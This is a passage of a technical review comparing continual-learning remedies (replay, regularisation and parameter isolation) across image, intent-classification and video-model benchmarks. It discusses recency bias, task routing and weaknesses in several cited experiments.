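ImageNet-R is hardest because unrelated classes can share an artistic style, such as a sketch or a cartoon, so the frozen features separate the tasks less clearly. The difference between the last two columns includes the performance lost by averaging three updates as well as by choosing wrongly.

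Choosing the wrong task's update doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. When Heidari and colleagues used only the highest-scoring update on ImageNet-R, the model classified 71.1% of images correctly, slightly more than the 69.7% for which the selector had picked the right task. An earlier selector had picked the right task for only 46.7% of these images, but the improvement raised final accuracy by just 0.6 points. How the updates are combined can matter more. In a related version of the system, adding three updates at full strength instead of averaging them lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 26 points.

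### Recency bias in the shared output layer

Even if the model selects the right update, an output layer trained on one task after another can still favour the newest classes. Heidari and colleagues show this with an ordinary linear output layer on the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks. They froze all the old updates but did not rebalance the output layer, and accuracy was only 9.1%. A model that got every image of the newest task right and all others wrong would score 5%.

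Their remedy is to compute the output layer directly instead of training it step by step. Let h be an image's features with its own task's update, plus a constant 1 for the bias. The weights are

W = (G + λI)⁻¹ U

where G is the sum over classes of the average of hhᵀ, the columns of U are the class means of h, and λ is a small constant. This is the least-squares solution with every class weighted equally. New classes only add terms to G and columns to U, so the order of the tasks makes no difference. In a comparison with the same updates and selector, this layer scored 2.2 points higher on CIFAR-100 than a linear layer rebalanced on stored features, and needed about 1% of the storage.

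The same bias probably explains why methods with a frozen body gained so much when Li and colleagues made them classify using stored class averages. InfLoRA, the third method in the table, adds low-rank updates in directions chosen to disturb old tasks as little as possible.

| Method | ImageNet-R, 100 tasks: linear | Class averages | CIFAR-100, 50 tasks: linear | Class averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
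| L2P | 34.4% | 68.6% | 63.7% | 85.3% |
| DualPrompt | 27.4% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 86.3% |
| InfLoRA | 38.9% | 72.5% | 58.1% | 84.9% |

Li and colleagues take the larger gap over 100 tasks as a sign that the bias grows with the number of tasks. The two series also use different images, which may partly explain the larger gap.

Giving each task its own frozen output layer prevents later training from lowering the old scores, but, as with masking, training never compares classes from different tasks. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning*, studied this in a vision transformer with a frozen output layer for each task and low-rank updates that all add to one shared body. Giving the trained model the task each image came from corrected about 80% of its errors, averaged over five benchmarks. That figure somewhat overstates the problem,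 because a jointly trained model would also make fewer errors if it chose among five CIFAR-100 classes instead of 100.

Differences in scale between the output layers explain little of the error. When Xu and colleagues rescaled each layer's highest logit with its mean and standard deviation on that task's training images, accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +0.4 points.

Xu and colleagues found a better explanation in how each task's layer responds to features that the task rarely uses. Suppose the features of cows vary only along the first of two dimensions, and the weights for "cow" are (2, 1). A cow at (3, 0) scores 6, but a cat at (1, 5) scores 7, with 5 of those points coming from the second dimension. Halving the weight on that dimension lowers the cat's score to 4.5 and leaves the cow's at 6. They make this correction for every task, using the main directions in which the task's training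 features vary. They also raise or lower a task's scores according to how well the image fits that task's feature distribution and its nearest class average.

These corrections need no further training. They raised accuracy from 84.3% to 88.6% on CIFAR-100, from 75.9% to 79.5% on ImageNet-R and from 73.6% to 84.4% on CUB-200. Across eight other methods with a shared body, the average gain was 4.4 points. The corrected models still scored well below the same models when given the task identity.

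## How the three kinds of remedy compare in the same experiment

Most of the results so far come from studies that each tested one kind of remedy, using different models, data and test settings. Abrahamyan and Kumar trained the same three networks with one method of each kind, alone and in every combination. They used maximally interfered retrieval for replay, Learning without Forgetting for regularisation and HAT for parameter isolation.

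### Ten tasks of sorting user requests

Their dataset, CLINC150, contains short requests to a dialogue system, each labelled with one of 150 intents. Each intent has about 100 training requests and 30 test requests. The researchers divided the intents into ten tasks with no intents in common, or 15 per task if the split was even. They trained a small Transformer encoder, a feed-forward network that averages the word vectors of a request, and a recurrent network that reads the words in order. None was pre-trained. Average accuracy after the tenth task was:

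| Method | Transformer | Feed-forward | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 87.1% | 87.7% | 84.5% |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 10.2% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Replay | 74.4% | 19.3% | 58.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 52.5% | 0.7% | 18.9% |
| HAT | 13.0% | 41.3% | 9.4% |
| Replay + Learning without Forgetting | 75.3% | 2.5% | 73.2% |
| Replay + HAT | 87.3% | 97.4% | 87.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting + HAT | 32.4% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
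| All three | 87.1% | 84.8% | 90.6% |

After sequential fine-tuning, each network scored about what it would if it remembered only one task in ten. These plain networks almost certainly had to choose among all the intents in the test. A network that chose only among the 15 intents of the right task would get about 7% of each forgotten task right by chance, which would bring its average to about 16%.

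In the Transformer, replay alone did far better than either of the other two methods alone. Adding HAT to replay raised the score by 13 points, matching joint training, while adding Learning without Forgetting raised it by only one. HAT and Learning without Forgetting together scored lower than Learning without Forgetting alone. In the feed-forward network, HAT did much better than replay, and Learning without Forgetting scored 0.7%, which is what guessing among 150 intents would give.

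### Two puzzling results for HAT

With HAT, a method meant to prevent forgetting, the Transformer's backward transfer was −90.6 points, averaged over the stages of training. A network can't lose 91 points on a task unless it first scored at least 91%, so the Transformer had learned the tasks well and then forgotten them. This is evidence against Abrahamyan and Kumar's suggestion that HAT restricted learning too much.

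The feed-forward network's score of 97.4% with replay and HAT is also puzzling, because it is almost ten points above joint training. Both results may depend on whether the network received a task label at test time. *Neural Networks Remember More* (2025) points out that isolation methods often need this label to select the right part of the model, and Serrà and colleagues' original HAT does. Abrahamyan and Kumar don't state whether they supplied one.

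If they did, the gates would have narrowed the network's choice to 15 intents, while the jointly trained network had to choose among 150. This could explain the 97.4%. But HAT alone should then have forgotten little, unless training damaged something the gates don't protect, such as the output layer that all tasks share.

If they didn't, the network may have used the newest task's gates for every request. Old requests would then have passed through units selected for other intents, which could explain why HAT alone forgot almost everything. The paper's pseudocode is consistent with this, because it applies the current task's gates to the whole batch, including the replayed requests. Replay would then have taught the network to handle old requests through the new gates. But this doesn't explain the 97.4%, so the task label can't account for both results by itself.

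Abrahamyan and Kumar propose that continual learning methods can improve generalisation by acting as regularisers. Regularisation seems unlikely to explain a ten-point gain, since the same combination gained only three points over joint training in the recurrent network and almost none in the Transformer. The joint baseline may have been weak. One passage in the paper describes tuning the training settings on the early tasks, while another describes tuning them on the full dataset. If the first is right, settings chosen for 15 intents might not suit 150.

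The paper also does not give the size of the replay buffer. If the buffer held a large share of the 15,000 training requests, replay was nearly the same as joint training by design. All the results come from a single random seed, so the difference between 74.4% and 75.3% means little, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 74% for replay and 13% for HAT.

### Changing the number of trainable layers

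The ranking of methods can also depend on how much of the network is trained. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, tested five methods on five image datasets in the task-incremental setting. They used a ResNet-18 without pre-training, rather than a Transformer, and trained either all eight of its blocks or only the last one, two, three or six.

Three of the methods were regularisation methods: a version of EWC, Learning without Forgetting, and SI, which also penalises changes to important weights. GEM uses stored examples to block updates that would raise the loss on old tasks. The paper cites DER as a method that expands the network but describes it as replay of stored logits, so the comparison may not include parameter isolation at all. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the results were:

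| Method | Last block: accuracy | Last block: forgetting | All blocks: accuracy | All blocks: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 63% | 2 | 80% | 3 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 62% | 5 | 80% | 7 |
| SI | 57% | 4 | 63% | 18 |
| EWC | 52% | 2 | 65% | 3 |
| GEM | 52% | 15 | 71% | 16 |

When all blocks were trainable, SI fell from third place to last, and GEM rose from joint last to third. DER and Learning without Forgetting stayed in the top two places.

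Iordache and colleagues measured how closely the rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Over 11 task orders, the average ranged from 0.49 on images of clothing to 0.79 on handwritten Japanese characters. Five methods form ten pairs, so between one and three pairs typically switched order. Many of the switches on the clothing images probably involved methods with nearly equal scores, because accuracy there varied a lot with task order.

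The experiment used the same hyperparameters at every depth, which may have favoured some methods at some depths. The frozen layers also had random weights, so the results for the last block are weak evidence about freezing the body of a pre-trained Transformer.

### Counting memory in megabytes

A fair comparison should also count what each method stores. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 methods by the memory they need beyond the network itself, whether for images, features, prompts or copies of the model. On CIFAR-100, the prompt method CODA-Prompt reached 83.8% accuracy with 15.7 megabytes, while L2P used over 440 megabytes and scored lower. RanPAC, which applies a fixed random projection to pre-trained features, had the best balance of accuracy and memory, reaching 90.6% with 16 megabytes. EWC and Learning without Forgetting used little memory but had some of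 the lowest scores.

Replay depended much more on its memory budget. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 megabytes to 91% with 100. A 100-megabyte buffer can hold about two thirds of the training set, so the higher score is close to a joint-training result.

The comparison is unequal despite the shared budget, because most of the replay and regularisation methods used convolutional networks trained from scratch, whereas the prompt methods used a pre-trained vision transformer whose size isn't counted in the budget. With a single pass over CIFAR-100, DualPrompt reached 76.2%, the replay method ER-ACE 24.7% and EWC 5.3%. Much of the gap between DualPrompt and ER-ACE probably comes from pre-training.

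In another experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues found that pre-training doesn't always decide the ranking. They combined five image collections that include digits, letters, clothing, animals and vehicles. In one version, each collection was a task. In the other, they shuffled the classes across tasks, so one task could include both dogs and the digit 7.

| Method | Kind | One collection per task | Shuffled classes |
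|---|---|---|---|
| ER-ACE | replay | 85.9% | 82.7% |
| iCaRL | replay | 81.2% | 81.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | regularisation | 39.8% | 54.9% |
| EWC | regularisation | 26.2% | 28.7% |
| InfLoRA | isolation | 83.7% | 57.1% |
| DualPrompt | isolation | 73.5% | 52.8% |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | isolation | 52.9% | 76.8% |

Replay hardly changed, while InfLoRA and DualPrompt lost more than 20 points each. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that prompt methods rely on what the classes of a task have in common, so one prompt works poorly for unrelated classes. Shuffling may also make it harder to choose the right prompt, because the style of an image no longer reveals its task. MoE-Adapter4CL, which can send different classes within a task to different adapters, improved by 24 points. With shuffled classes, the results of both MoE-Adapter4CL and InfLoRA varied considerably between runs, but InfLoRA's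 drop is too large to dismiss as noise.

### Ten methods on two large video models

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the most even comparison of the three kinds of remedy on large pre-trained models, reported in *CL-VISTA*. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about videos. The eight tasks began with counting and spatial perception, then covered subjects such as traffic, films and sport, and ended with reasoning. Each method used one epoch of training per task, and the methods with replay kept 100 examples from each task, at most 0.5% of that task's data. Another language model graded the answers, so that a correct answer in an unexpected format still counted.

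Nearly all the methods trained low-rank updates. O-LoRA adds a new update for each task and penalises overlap with earlier ones, and RegLoRA penalises changes to the positions where earlier updates were largest. DISCO keeps a separate update for each task and chooses one by comparing the question's text with stored task features. MR-LoRA also keeps separate updates, but uses its stored examples to train the model itself to choose one.

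The table shows final accuracy on the eight tasks and the average score on five other video benchmarks that weren't used in training.

| Method | Video-LLaVA: tasks | Video-LLaVA: other benchmarks | VideoLLaMA2: tasks | VideoLLaMA2: other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.3% | 32.7 | 54.4% | 41.2 |
| Joint training | 77.9% | 42.6 | 78.5% | 47.1 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 68.6% | 43.9 | 68.8% | 44.5 |
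| Replay | 71.0% | 44.7 | 72.9% | 48.8 |
| O-LoRA | 53.5% | 24.8 | 65.9% | 31.4 |
| RegLoRA | 54.0% | 38.7 | 57.5% | 37.9 |
| DISCO | 77.4% | 37.9 | 76.6% | 42.5 |
| MR-LoRA | 79.0% | 39.0 | 78.2% | 40.0 |

DISCO and MR-LoRA came close to joint training on the eight tasks, while both regularisation methods, O-LoRA and RegLoRA, did worse than sequential fine-tuning with no protection against forgetting. On VideoLLaMA2, O-LoRA forgot nothing but averaged only 65.6% just after learning each task, compared with 78.4% for sequential fine-tuning. RegLoRA learned the tasks almost as well as sequential fine-tuning, but then lost 21.6 points to forgetting.

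On the other benchmarks, replay beat both isolation methods. Guo and colleagues attribute this to over-specialisation, in which separate updates preserve each task but don't combine what the model has learned when it handles unfamiliar videos. Sequential fine-tuning also beat the isolation methods, so a method can have almost no measured forgetting and still leave the model less useful on new material.

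The methods didn't use equal resources. DISCO took nearly three times as long as sequential fine-tuning to answer questions, and MR-LoRA needed the most storage. The regularisation methods added about four hours of training per task, which Guo and colleagues attribute mainly to inefficient implementations. DISCO and MR-LoRA also had a listed rank of 256 and eight updates, while replay had a rank of 32 and one update. If the 256 was divided evenly, each task also had a rank of 32, but the isolation methods still had more trainable weights overall.

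Separate parameters don't guarantee a good result. HiDe, which keeps separate updates only in the top layer and merges the rest, scored 54.4% and 48.8% on the eight tasks. The comparison also depends on the choice of tasks. Guo and colleagues found almost no forgetting, even with sequential fine-tuning, on two older video benchmarks that split one dataset by question type, so those benchmarks can't be used to tell good remedies from bad ones.

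### Rankings that hold across studies

Replay beat regularisation in all three networks on CLINC150, in both video models and in the shuffled image tasks. The main exception is Iordache and colleagues' task-incremental experiment on CIFAR-100, where Learning without Forgetting beat GEM. GEM uses its stored examples only to constrain updates, and the task-incremental setting doesn't require the comparisons between old and new classes that replay provides.

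Some studies may underrate replay. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) argue in *SuRe* that earlier comparisons on language models gave the task boundaries to other methods but not to replay. When they gave replay the boundaries too and stored the examples with the highest loss, it had the best overall average on sequences of text-classification tasks, with a buffer of 2% of the data.

However, replay doesn't always score higher than plain fine-tuning, and it takes more computation. On eight language tasks, Cho and colleagues measured an average score of 0.35 for fine-tuning and between 0.33 and 0.40 for replay across four memory sizes. Replay took 2.3 to 3.3 times as long as fine-tuning.

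Regularisation's ranking varies more, and pre-training seems to help it. In *From Weights to Features* (2026), EWC and SI removed about two thirds of the forgetting in language models, and MAS removed about half, but a method with replay still had the highest or second-highest retention. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) found that EWC applied to low-rank updates was about as stable as InfLoRA and better at learning new tasks. The poor results of O-LoRA and RegLoRA therefore don't extend to every penalty on a pre-trained model.

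Parameter isolation ranked last among the single methods in the CLINC150 Transformer and first in the video models, where DISCO and MR-LoRA could usually select the right update. In both studies, combining isolation with stored examples gave the best result for a Transformer, although MR-LoRA uses those examples only to choose between updates.

Marek and colleagues found that a language model trained with a single low-rank update learned less of the new material and forgot more of the old than one trained with full fine-tuning. Replay with a KL penalty led to the least forgetting.
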